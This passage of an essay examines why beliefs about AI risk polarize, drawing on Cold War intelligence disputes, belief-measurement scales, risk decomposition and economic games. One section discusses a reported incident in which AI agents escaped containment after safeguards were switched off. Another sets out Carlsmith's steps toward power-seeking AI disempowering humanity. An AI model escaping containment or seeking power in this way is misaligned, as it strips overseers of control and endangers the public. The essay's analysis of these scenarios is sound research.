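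Real people can often foresee how their opinions will change. Someone who moves to a city where nearly everyone works in AI safety can guess which way their view of AI will go. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that many changes of belief are predictable in this way because people sort themselves into like-minded groups. He thinks such changes can still be rational, but that a different theory is needed to show it. Jern's account therefore explains reactions to a surprise, such as an unexpected announcement, better than it explains how two communities slowly drift apart over years.

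### A silence in Soviet missile tests

The candour example has a close counterpart in foreign policy. Here the evidence is a rival's offer to cut its army, and observers are judging the chance that the rival wants peace. An observer who thinks the rival's offers reflect its aims will be reassured. Another may think that an aggressor makes such offers to lull its enemies, while a peaceful state avoids them for fear of looking weak. With the same numbers as before, the first observer's estimate rises from 50% to 85%, and the second's falls from 50% to 40%.

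American intelligence agencies disagreed in this way in the late 1950s, when they were estimating how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing them for a long period. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the US Air Force thought this meant that the missiles worked and were already being deployed quickly, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought it meant the missiles had problems.

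Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. The Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile and had deployed only four. A December 1957 estimate had allowed for as many as 500 by mid-1961. The agencies had made a similar mistake about heavy bombers, projecting 700 to 800 when the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers.

Garthoff blames the missile error on poor information and on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. Analysts considered these assumptions prudent, because underestimating the enemy could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to unnecessary defence spending. Garthoff thinks they overlooked the possibility that Soviet plans partly depended on US actions, in which case the extra spending could itself have increased the threat, as in Jervis's spiral model. But the agencies also erred in the other direction,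 underestimating Soviet military spending and the number of medium bombers in the mid-1950s.

### An enemy who can do nothing right

In *The belief system and national images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, thought about the Soviet Union. Holsti started from the idea that leaders act on their image of another country, whether or not it is accurate. He called Dulles's way of thinking the "inherent bad faith model". Someone who thinks this way presumes that a state is implacably hostile, and ignores contrary evidence or dismisses it as propaganda or a sign of weakness.

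*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines Dulles's public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" that followed Stalin's death in 1953, on Soviet disarmament efforts, and on his own policy of brinkmanship. It finds that he tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. Such an argument is self-sealing because its advocate can reinterpret any challenge as support.

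Distrust becomes self-sealing when someone treats friendly and hostile acts alike as proof of hostility. Dulles could have distrusted Soviet peace offers without making this error. He could have considered them worthless as evidence, as long as he also learned nothing from their absence. Or he could have considered them a trick and become more worried when they came, as long as he was somewhat reassured when they stopped.

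Later research suggests that Dulles's beliefs were less closed to new evidence than this. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, found that Dulles and President Eisenhower changed their perceptions of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, after years of change there. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Reassessing John Foster Dulles*, more than sixty Cold War scholars came away from a conference with a "complex and even contradictory view" of him. They heard new information about Project Solarium, a secret review of all American foreign policy. Dulles had initiated it early in the administration, which suggests that he was at least willing to hear alternatives.

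His public statements also may not reflect his private beliefs. A secretary of state who thinks an enemy may be softening still has reasons to sound unconvinced, such as keeping allies together or getting a better offer.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s, American intelligence agencies had much better pictures of Soviet weapons but still disagreed about what the weapons were for. A board of outside advisers to President Ford believed the agencies had been underestimating Soviet progress. According to a Senate Intelligence Committee report, the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" in August 1975, a proposal the board repeated in April 1976. This led to Team B, a group of outside experts led by the historian Richard Pipes. The group had twelve weeks to examine the same data as the government's analysts.

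Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says that the group's members were chosen from people already known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They concluded that Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded", wanted superiority in every kind of weapon, and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's main criticism of the agencies was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders would think as Americans did. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted their missiles only to deter an attack. Team B also thought the analysts had relied too much on technical data, such as weapons counts, and neglected Soviet military doctrine. It thought they had judged each weapons programme separately and so missed the programmes' combined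 significance.

This belief about Soviet aims affected how Team B judged Soviet forces. Someone who thinks a government only wants to deter attack will see its civil defence programme as a precaution, while someone who thinks it wants to win a nuclear war will see the same shelters as part of its plan to win. Team B examined ten such areas, including civil defence, mobile missiles and a new bomber, and found that the agencies had played down the threat in every one.

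Team B also argued that Soviet leaders were cautious because the balance of power was still against them, and that they would become bolder once it shifted. On this account, their caution was no evidence of peaceful aims. But later events could still count against the theory, because it implied that Soviet behaviour would change. Team B warned of a threat that might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

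Later judgments of Team B are mixed. The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of Team B's criticism and agreed that analysts had made too little effort to understand Soviet motives. But the reviewers found that Team B's report lacked documentation, and they called its charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, still defends the critique in *From the Archives* (2025), which holds that some of the same errors continue to distort American assessments of adversaries.

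Team B's picture of the Soviet threat has held up less well. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the fear that the Soviet Union was nearly able to destroy American missiles in a first strike. The outcome of such an attack would have been very uncertain, and the United States would have kept formidable forces to retaliate with, so the Soviet Union probably could not have gained politically from the capability. Yet Team B's conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions. Militarist Monitor, an advocacy site hostile to the people involved, adds in *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* that Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s, about when Team B was writing.

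Team B was right that its opponents had an unstated assumption about Soviet motives. But it replaced that assumption with another, and the exercise's organisers had chosen the team's members because they held it. So the fact that Team B reached a gloomy conclusion is almost no evidence that it was true, although the team's arguments could still have been good. The same applies to a panel on AI risk whose organisers choose only people who are already worried, or only people who are not.

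### Motivated reasoning and group loyalty

All the readers in the candour example want to know the truth. In motivated reasoning, people interpret evidence to reach a conclusion they want to be true. People may also reject evidence out of group loyalty, to keep the respect of friends or colleagues, even if the conclusion itself doesn't bother them. Either can produce the same pattern of opinions as honest distrust of a source.

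People aren't necessarily biased when they think evidence against their beliefs is probably flawed. Even the researchers who ran the death penalty experiment accepted that people may reasonably doubt reports of miraculous births or herbal cures for cancer. They objected to people dismissing an unwelcome study and then using the other study to strengthen the belief that led them to dismiss the first. Jern and colleagues answer that this can also be correct, if the dismissed result really was more likely to be a mistake.

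One way to tell the difference is to see whether a person's opinion of a source changes with what it says. Someone who dismisses an AI lab's warnings as marketing should be at least as suspicious of its claims that a model is safe or will cure diseases, and someone who believes every warning needs a reason to doubt its reassurances.

The largest of the relevant experiments suggests that most people don't reject evidence just because of their politics. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, people at both extremes are the most rigid, or all groups are equally rigid because loyalty helps any group survive. They jointly designed two studies with a total of 6,181 American participants. Participants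 rated the accuracy of political statements, such as the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents or that state economies do better under Republican governors. They then saw evidence for each statement and rated the statement again.

Depending on the statement and the study, 54% to 68% of participants moved towards the evidence, and 11% to 25% moved away from it. The average shift was 13 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. People one standard deviation more conservative shifted about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme shifted 1 to 1.5 points less. Bowes and colleagues doubt that effects this small have much practical importance.

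But the researchers also chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, mostly universities. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed the disagreement about trust that pushes readers of the laboratory's announcement apart. Jern's account would predict this result for people who trust a source to a similar degree. The result can't show how people respond to news from a company they distrust. Some participants may also have moved towards the evidence because they guessed that the researchers expected it, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

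### An evening at Harvard

A small study examined how people respond to the argument about AI itself. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, followed by audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from 89 people who estimated, both before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

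The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. (One further person had heard nothing at all.)

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
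| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the hour-long talk, familiarity had no clear relation to people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar were noticeably more worried than the more familiar, so the same arguments had affected the two groups differently.

Bayes' rule gives a simple reason to expect this. Someone who has already read the book gets little new evidence from hearing its argument again, whereas a newcomer may be hearing it for the first time. The newcomer can therefore change their view more, even if neither person is closed-minded. The fall among self-described experts would be more interesting if it came from more than two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from Kestin's objection that language models could be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

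The study has weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and no comparison group heard a different speaker. People answered the second survey straight after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The surveys also had no questions about trust in companies or views of human nature, so the study can't show whether those beliefs affected whose views shifted.

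### Reading the Hugging Face attack

The public reactions to the Hugging Face attack were less polarised than they looked. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who called OpenAI's disclosure mostly publicity, distrusts the company, as the suspicious reader does. But he didn't claim that the disclosure made AI safer, so it may not have changed his view of the danger.

Marcus shared some of this distrust but still took the incident as a warning. The two judgments are compatible because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. A reader who believes nothing OpenAI publishes still has good reason to believe that somebody broke in, but could still doubt OpenAI's account of how capable the models were.

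After outside investigators reported, people disagreed less about whether the company was telling the truth and more about how careful it had been. The AI safety executive who spoke to CBS blamed the whole field's ignorance, and Higgins blamed OpenAI. A second invented example shows how much difference the level of care can make. Suppose agents that are hard to control would escape strict containment 50% of the time and sloppy containment 90% of the time, while agents that are easy to control would escape 5% and 80% of the time.

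Two readers each think there is a 50% chance that the agents are hard to control. One is 90% sure that the containment was strict, and news of an escape raises her estimate to about 81%. The other is 90% sure that it was sloppy, and the same news raises his only to about 54%. They now disagree widely, but both have moved in the same direction. The second reader may be just as alarmed as the first, because a company that is careless about containing its agents is dangerous in another way. He would welcome Dignum's call for testing obligations and liability.

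Near-misses are more likely to move people's views in opposite directions. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns and judge a system by whether it contains them, while opponents take any breakdown as a sign that the system is unsafe. Someone who thinks like the supporters could point out that Hugging Face contained the attack, and someone who thinks like the opponents would answer that the agents should never have got out.

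These comments were all made after the attack, so we can't tell from them whether it changed anyone's mind or only prompted people to repeat what they already thought. To find out, a pollster would need estimates from the same people before and after an incident, along with their earlier opinion of the company involved. The containment question is easier to settle, because investigators can establish which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and the company could let outsiders repeat the test with all of them on.

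## Can these beliefs be written down and measured?

Researchers can't tell whether an incident changed people's minds unless they know what those people believed beforehand. Psychologists have asked people about human nature since at least the 1950s, and political scientists have ways to estimate the beliefs of leaders who won't answer questionnaires. Estimates of AI risk also depend on beliefs about people and states, which become visible when forecasters split their estimates into steps.

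### Asking about people

In 1964 Lawrence Wrightsman published the Philosophies of Human Nature scale, which has 84 statements. People answer each one from +3 (agree strongly) to −3 (disagree strongly), with no zero for those who are undecided. Anderson (1969), in *Philosophy of Human Nature as a Function of Political Preference*, reprints the whole scale. Its six subscales have 14 statements each, so a person can score from −42 to +42 on each:

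- trustworthiness ("Most people are basically honest")
- altruism ("Most people would stop and help a person whose car is disabled")
- independence ("It's a rare person who will go against the crowd", where agreement lowers the score)
- strength of will and rationality ("The average person is largely the master of his own fate")
- complexity ("People are too complex to ever be understood fully")
- variability ("People are quite different in their basic interests")

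The first four add up to a score for how favourable a person's view of human nature is, from −168 to +168.

The subscales separately measure opinions that people often combine when arguing about AI. Someone who thinks people are honest but easily led could trust the head of an AI company, yet doubt that an engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model would defy his colleagues and report it. The variability subscale also covers whether people can change, which is part of what divides Sowell's two visions. One of its statements is about whether religion, psychotherapy or a charm course can alter someone's basic personality.

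Anderson gave the scale to 120 Republicans and Democrats in one county in Washington State and found no difference between the parties on any subscale. Adults thought better of people than students did, and those who were not active in politics thought better of people than activists did. He could not tell whether the parties had the same view of human nature or the scale was too insensitive to show a difference. According to Anderson, the sociologist Morris Rosenberg had a similar result in 1956, when he found that people with more faith in others answered some specific political questions differently but did not favour a particular party.

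Rosenberg's scale had only five questions. *Faith in People* quotes one of them, an early version of the general trust question, in which respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in your dealings with people". A single question is easy to add to a survey about AI, but researchers can't check the answers against those to similar questions. The two options are also compatible, since a shopkeeper may believe that nearly all his customers are honest and still lock the till.

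Longer scales avoid some of these problems. *Trust in People* describes a 30-question scale that separates general trust from caution and from trust in people one already knows. Someone who trusts colleagues but distrusts strangers might be comfortable with AI only if his employer controls it.

The items on all of these scales are mainly about most people or the average person, which is a serious weakness for judging misuse. Suppose one person thinks that 1 in 100 people would do great harm with a powerful AI, and another thinks that 1 in 100,000 would. Both can strongly agree that most people are honest. But if a million people had such an AI, the first would expect 10,000 attackers and the second would expect ten. The scales also have no items about the unusual people who rise to the top of companies and governments. A more useful question would be how many out of 100 possible heads of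 an AI company would seize power illegally if they expected to succeed, because the answer is a number that can be used directly in an estimate of risk.

People may also give the answer that makes them look good. They may avoid saying that most people are selfish because it can sound unpleasant, or, in some circles, that most people are kind because it can sound naive. *Further evidence for the reliability and validity* (1983) found that a similar questionnaire, the Belief in Human Benevolence Scale, had satisfactory reliability but that this habit affected its scores.

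### Asking about the world and about states

*Primal World Beliefs* (Clifton, Baker and colleagues, 2018) presents a questionnaire that measures still more general beliefs, about the character of the world as a whole. To find out what people believe about it, the researchers collected descriptions of the world from sacred texts, novels, films, speeches and about 80,000 tweets. The final version of the questionnaire has 99 statements and measures 26 beliefs, called primals. The broadest is that the world is good, and below it are the beliefs that the world is safe, enticing and alive.

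These beliefs may affect how people interpret ambiguous situations, much as priors do. Pessimism will seem prudent to someone who thinks most things turn out badly and paranoid to someone who thinks misfortune is rare, though both may be trying to be realistic.

The table shows how reliable the questionnaire was for four beliefs that seem relevant to AI. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements about one belief, with a maximum of 1. The other columns give the correlation between people's scores on two occasions.

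| Belief about the world | Cronbach's alpha | After 2 weeks | After 9 months | After 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Cooperative | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Improvable | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A typical statement about cooperation is "The world runs on trust and cooperation way more than suspicion and competition." The researchers used 29 statements to measure the broad belief that the world is safe, and it was steadier over time than beliefs they measured with four or five. Some of the figures for steadiness over nine months are probably too low, because they compare two versions of the questionnaire.

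Scores stayed fairly stable at the 19-month retest, which suggests that they reflect more than passing moods. The retest took place the day after the 2017 terrorist attack in Manchester, and after Donald Trump's election as US president. One participant wrote, "If Hillary Clinton had won, I'd be answering totally differently." However, stability was measured by correlation, which would not reveal a change that affected everyone equally. Clifton and colleagues also had some participants report their mood before the questionnaire and others after it. When mood came first, its correlation with the belief that the world is good was weaker, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

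They also accounted for some people's tendency to agree with everything, which affects surveys about AI too. They phrased 39 of the 99 statements so that agreement lowers the score, and adjusted each person's answers for their general tendency to agree. Researchers could use the same methods to find out whether people who worry about AI really favour its military use or just tend to choose high numbers.

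Clifton and colleagues expect that people are mostly unaware of holding these beliefs. That makes self-report awkward, since a person may never have thought about whether the world is cooperative before filling in a questionnaire. They therefore tell people not to overthink and to go with what first feels true. Another limit is that the statements concern the world in general, and a person may find life safe and beautiful but still think that governments are dangerous.

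For beliefs about governments, political scientists distinguish militant internationalism, a willingness to use military force abroad, from cooperative internationalism, a willingness to work with other countries on shared problems. They use a separate scale for each because a person can support both a strong army and strong treaties, or neither, and a single scale from hawk to dove would place both kinds of people in the middle. In the AI surveys, Jungherr and colleagues' statement that war is sometimes necessary is close to militant internationalism, and Lundgren and Tallberg's question about giving up some sovereignty to solve global problems is close to cooperative internationalism.

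Both scales measure mainly what people want their own country to do. They don't directly measure how likely people think a rival is to hold back, which the trust threshold requires. An American could support cooperation with China on principle and still expect China to cheat.

### Reading leaders from a distance

Presidents and prime ministers rarely answer psychologists' questionnaires, so researchers study what they say. Operational code analysis began in the early 1950s with Nathan Leites, who tried to work out the beliefs behind Soviet leaders' decisions. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, turned Leites's approach into general questions that every political leader has to answer. Later versions have ten questions, which White lists in *Profiling the President*. Five are philosophical, such as whether political life is essentially one of harmony or conflict and how far anyone can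 control history. The other five are about method, such as how to choose goals and when to act. Ole Holsti, who studied Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, helped develop the questions.

Early researchers answered these questions by reading closely. Since 1998 many researchers have used the Verbs in Context System, which codes the verbs in a leader's statements on a scale from punishing (−3), threatening (−2) and opposing (−1), through neutral, to supporting (+1), promising (+2) and rewarding (+3). Software can now do the coding.

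The first index, P-1, measures how friendly or hostile a leader thinks the political world is. It uses only verbs that describe what others do:

P-1 = (cooperative verbs − conflictual verbs) / (cooperative verbs + conflictual verbs)

P-1 runs from −1 (most hostile) to +1 (most friendly). Suppose the head of an AI company says of foreign governments, "They punish honest researchers. They threaten their neighbours. They oppose inspections. They support our safety standard." One verb is cooperative and three are conflictual, so P-1 is (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5, which researchers label "definitely" hostile. If the speaker added, "We promised to share our methods," P-1 would not change, because that sentence is about the speaker's own side and counts towards a different index.

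Four sentences are far too few for a real score. The method is also crude, since it would presumably count "They oppose reckless experiments" as conflictual too, although the speaker means it as praise.

In *Individual Leaders and the State*, Walker, Schafer and Lambert (2025) tested what affects the index by scoring public statements by three Israeli prime ministers, Ariel Sharon, Ehud Olmert and Benjamin Netanyahu, in three-month periods. The number of terrorist attacks in a period had no clear effect on how hostile the leaders considered others, though they described Israel's own actions as more conflictual in periods with more attacks. Signs of distrust and self-confidence in a leader's speech predicted a hostile view of others much better than the number of attacks did.

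This is consistent with the index capturing a general belief and not just reflecting current events. But the software measured distrust and P-1 from the same statements, so the same angry passages may have affected both scores and created some of the connection. Other leaders' codes have changed after dramatic events. According to White, one study found that George W. Bush's beliefs became much more hostile after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

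White applied operational code analysis and a related method that measures personality traits to Donald Trump in his first term. She found that he deeply distrusted others and had a strong bias towards his own group. Trump's administration now makes American AI policy, but White was explaining his decisions on trade, alliances and other foreign policy.

Researchers could score the essays and testimony of AI executives and officials in the same way. They would need to compare each person with others in similar jobs. *Operational Code Analysis and Foreign Policy Roles* makes this possible for US presidents, with a data set that goes back to the early 1800s. An executive who wants the government to block exports of chips to China has a reason to make China sound hostile, whatever he believes. Private records can help. *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000) contrasts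 the president's public operational code for the Vietnam conflict with his Vietnam advisers' private one. But few companies would let researchers see the equivalent emails. Public statements are still useful for some purposes, since a rival government will react to what an executive says as well as to what he thinks.

### Splitting an estimate into steps

A person's estimate of AI risk already contains beliefs about people and states. To expose them, a researcher can ask for the probability of each step towards a catastrophe, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Here are the invented estimates of two forecasters, Anna and Ben:

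| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build very powerful AI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It has a dangerous flaw, or someone misuses it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| States race to develop it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| People fail to correct the problem in time | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All four | 14.4% | 0.96% |

Anna's final estimate is 15 times Ben's, although they agree completely about the technology. Her estimate for racing is three times his, and her estimate for failing to correct the problem is five times his. If Ben accepted her view of racing, his final estimate would rise to about 2.9%. If he accepted her view of correction instead, it would rise to 4.8%, so they should probably discuss correction first.

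Writing out the steps can also show where people with the same estimate disagree. Clara agrees with the others that powerful AI has a probability of 0.8, but she gives a dangerous flaw or misuse only 0.04, racing 0.6 and failure to correct 0.5. Her estimate is 0.96%, the same as Ben's. A report of a serious flaw in a new model might alarm Clara, whose estimate depends on such flaws being rare. Ben would be less alarmed, because he already thinks flaws are common and relies on people to fix them.

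Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI contains a well-known published estimate of this kind, for the period up to 2070. His steps, each assuming the ones before it, were:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive (40%).
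4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Together these come to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A belief about society can affect a forecast even if none of the forecast's steps mentions it. Carlsmith's steps have no separate step for a race between states, and they leave out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI. But someone who expects a race would probably raise several of his numbers. If they raised the second step to 95%, the fourth to 80% and the fifth to 60%, because they expected competitors to release faulty systems and be slow to withdraw them, the result would be about 11%, more than twice his original figure. Someone with Ben's faith in correction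 might lower only the fifth step, to 10%, and get about 1.3%.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also give the wrong answer, and a common mistake is to forget that the steps depend on one another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a race, and that people would fail to correct a dangerous problem 80% of the time in a race but only 20% of the time without one. The overall chance of failure is then 50%. Multiplying the two 50% figures gives a 25% chance of both a race and a failure, but the right answer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Anyone who believes that fear makes governments careless should expect this kind of dependence.

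A list of steps can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Anna's and Ben's estimates count only catastrophes that happen during a race. Ben thinks there is a 70% chance of no race. If he also thinks there is a 5% chance that people would fail to correct the problem without a race, that adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 1.1%. His total is then about 2.1%, more than double what he first reported. The omission affects Ben's estimate much more than Anna's because his faith in governments makes him think there will probably be no race.

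### Measuring how much an answer would matter

Forecasters can also say how their estimates would change if a particular event happened. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, the United States and China will break an agreement to limit AI. If they did, she would raise her estimate to 30%, and if they didn't, she would lower it to 5%.

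These numbers are consistent because the average of her two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her estimate today: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she had given a broken agreement a 50% chance, the average would have been 17.5%, and she would have had to change at least one of her numbers. This check is often useful because people find it easy to say that an event would greatly change their estimate without asking how the estimate should change if the event doesn't happen.

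One simple measure of the value of a crux is how far her estimate will probably move:

expected movement = 0.2 × 20 points + 0.8 × 5 points = 8 points

That is a lot for someone who starts at 10%, so her estimate depends heavily on how the two governments behave. Someone whose estimate would hardly move either way expects a catastrophe for other reasons or thinks one is very unlikely whatever governments do.

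Another measure is how much more accurate the answer would make her forecast. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her probabilities are right, her expected score is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After the answer, it will be either 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 or 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the weighted average of these is 0.08. The answer would reduce her expected squared error by about 11%.

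A crux that matters to one person won't necessarily bring two people together. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration judged questions by how far they were likely to narrow a disagreement, and even one of its best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair. If a and b are two people's estimates, one way to write the expected reduction is:

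|a − b| − [P(yes) × |a − b after a yes| + P(no) × |a − b after a no|]

Suppose the second person is a sceptic at 1%, who gives a broken agreement a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between the two forecasters is 9 percentage points. It would grow to 24.5 points if the agreement broke down and shrink to 4.5 if it held. The expected gap is 8.5 points by the worried forecaster's probabilities, which makes the question look almost useless for narrowing the disagreement, and 6.5 points by the sceptic's. They disagree about how much the question will narrow the gap because they disagree about how likely the two governments are to keep the agreement.

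These calculations assume that people can predict their own reactions, but some of the collaboration's concerned participants apparently underestimated how much politics would affect their forecasts. A researcher who wants to know which beliefs an estimate depends on should therefore also ask people again after the event.

### How much evidence is behind the number?

A precise percentage can hide how little someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that one number is a poor way to express uncertainty about an AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that probability.) Lohn compares the problem to rolling a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the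 sides you have seen. But the one star you have seen supports a probability of only 1/6, and the true probability could be as high as 4/6 if all three hidden sides have stars.

Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the higher one Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. He suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The probability is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

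Recording ignorance separately can be useful for beliefs about states. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an AI race at 90%. One has studied arms races for years and gives 0.45 for a race, 0.05 against and 0.5 for ignorance. The other has read a few articles and gives 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9. Both sets produce the same probability, but Belief is 45% for the first analyst and only 9% for the second. A government deciding whether to spend money on inspections would want to know how much of each estimate is ignorance.

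Lohn applies the idea to the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. The two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and still given probabilities 250 times apart, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it and the concerned group admitted much more ignorance. But from the arguments each group gave, he thinks their Beliefs probably differed too. Nobody asked the extra questions, so the probabilities alone can't show how much of the disagreement was about evidence for a catastrophe and how much was about evidence against one.

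The answers also affect how an official should combine experts' opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and the official might hear only those two numbers. If the experts regard the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, combined Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling their disagreement.

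Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining evidence is always best and that some give paradoxical results. Experts may also be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. His numbers can be as falsely precise as the ones they replace, because an expert who struggles to say whether the chance of a race is 60% or 90% is unlikely to know whether her ignorance is 0.5 or 0.7.

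Wide ranges are also hard to act on. In another of Lohn's examples, an expert with a probability of 25% has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. That is an honest way to admit near-total ignorance, but a government still has to decide whether to allow the next model. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the risk.

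### Stating the other side's view

Scales and probabilities can record a belief without showing whether people on the other side understand it. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised Sowell's classification of visions, proposed an ideological Turing test to check that understanding. A person tries to pass as someone with the opposite political views, and people who really hold those views judge the attempt. The test is modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation.

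For AI, a researcher could ask ten hawks and ten doves to each write a short case for slowing down, without revealing which side they are on. Doves would then read the unsigned essays and guess which ones fellow doves wrote. If they guessed right about half the time, the hawks would have passed the test. The doves would take the same test by writing a case for racing, with hawks as judges.

A hawk who thinks doves trust the Chinese government would probably fail, because many doves don't. They favour restraint because they think inspections would work, or because winning would be worthless if it ended in a loss of control. A dove who wrote that hawks don't care about safety would also fail, since some hawks, including Aschenbrenner, want a lead partly to have time to make AI safe. Each would then know that they had been arguing against a belief their opponents didn't hold.

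The adversarial collaboration checked whether each group knew the other's arguments, but this check was less strict than Caplan's test because nobody had to pass as a member of the other group. A person can list an opponent's arguments without knowing which ones the opponent finds convincing.

A good writer might pass the test by copying the other side's vocabulary, and careless judges might be easy to fool. Asking for numbers as well would make the test harder to fake. For example, Anna could guess the numbers in Ben's column of the table before seeing it. If she guessed that he assigns a low probability to a dangerous flaw, his actual numbers would show her that he takes the technical problem as seriously as she does and differs only in what he expects people to do about it.

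## What does behavioural research say about human nature?

A questionnaire can measure whether someone believes people are selfish, but testing whether that belief is true requires predictions that could turn out false. If people care only about their own gain, anonymous players in an economic game who will never meet again should give nothing away, never repay a stranger's trust and never pay to punish a cheat. If people are decent, most of them should do all three, at least when it doesn't cost much. Economists have tested these predictions in laboratories with real money, and in one large experiment they used lost wallets to test people's honesty.

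### Giving money away and giving it back

In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money and lets them pass any part of it to another player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep it all. In experiments by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, dictators passed on an average of 18%, or 27% if they knew the recipient's family name. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that giving fell by about half when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Dictators are not purely selfish, but some of their generosity depends on who might find out.

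In some versions of the dictator game, the dictator can also take money from the recipient. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that this option made no statistically significant difference to giving. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, part of an online record of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and found that the option clearly reduced giving, though Engel's other results held up. Perhaps some dictators give only because keeping everything looks mean, and keeping their own money looks decent when they could also have taken the recipient's.

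Trust games come closer to testing whether people keep their word. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) gave an investor and a trustee 10 units of money each. The investor could send some to the trustee and say how much he wanted back. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. The trustee had promised nothing, and each pair played once, anonymously.

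Of the 24 trustees, 19 returned something and five kept everything. Investors sent 6.5 units on average and got back 7.8, about three-quarters of what they had asked for. Trusting a stranger was therefore profitable on average, although the investors paired with the five who kept everything lost all they had sent.

### Cooperation and punishment

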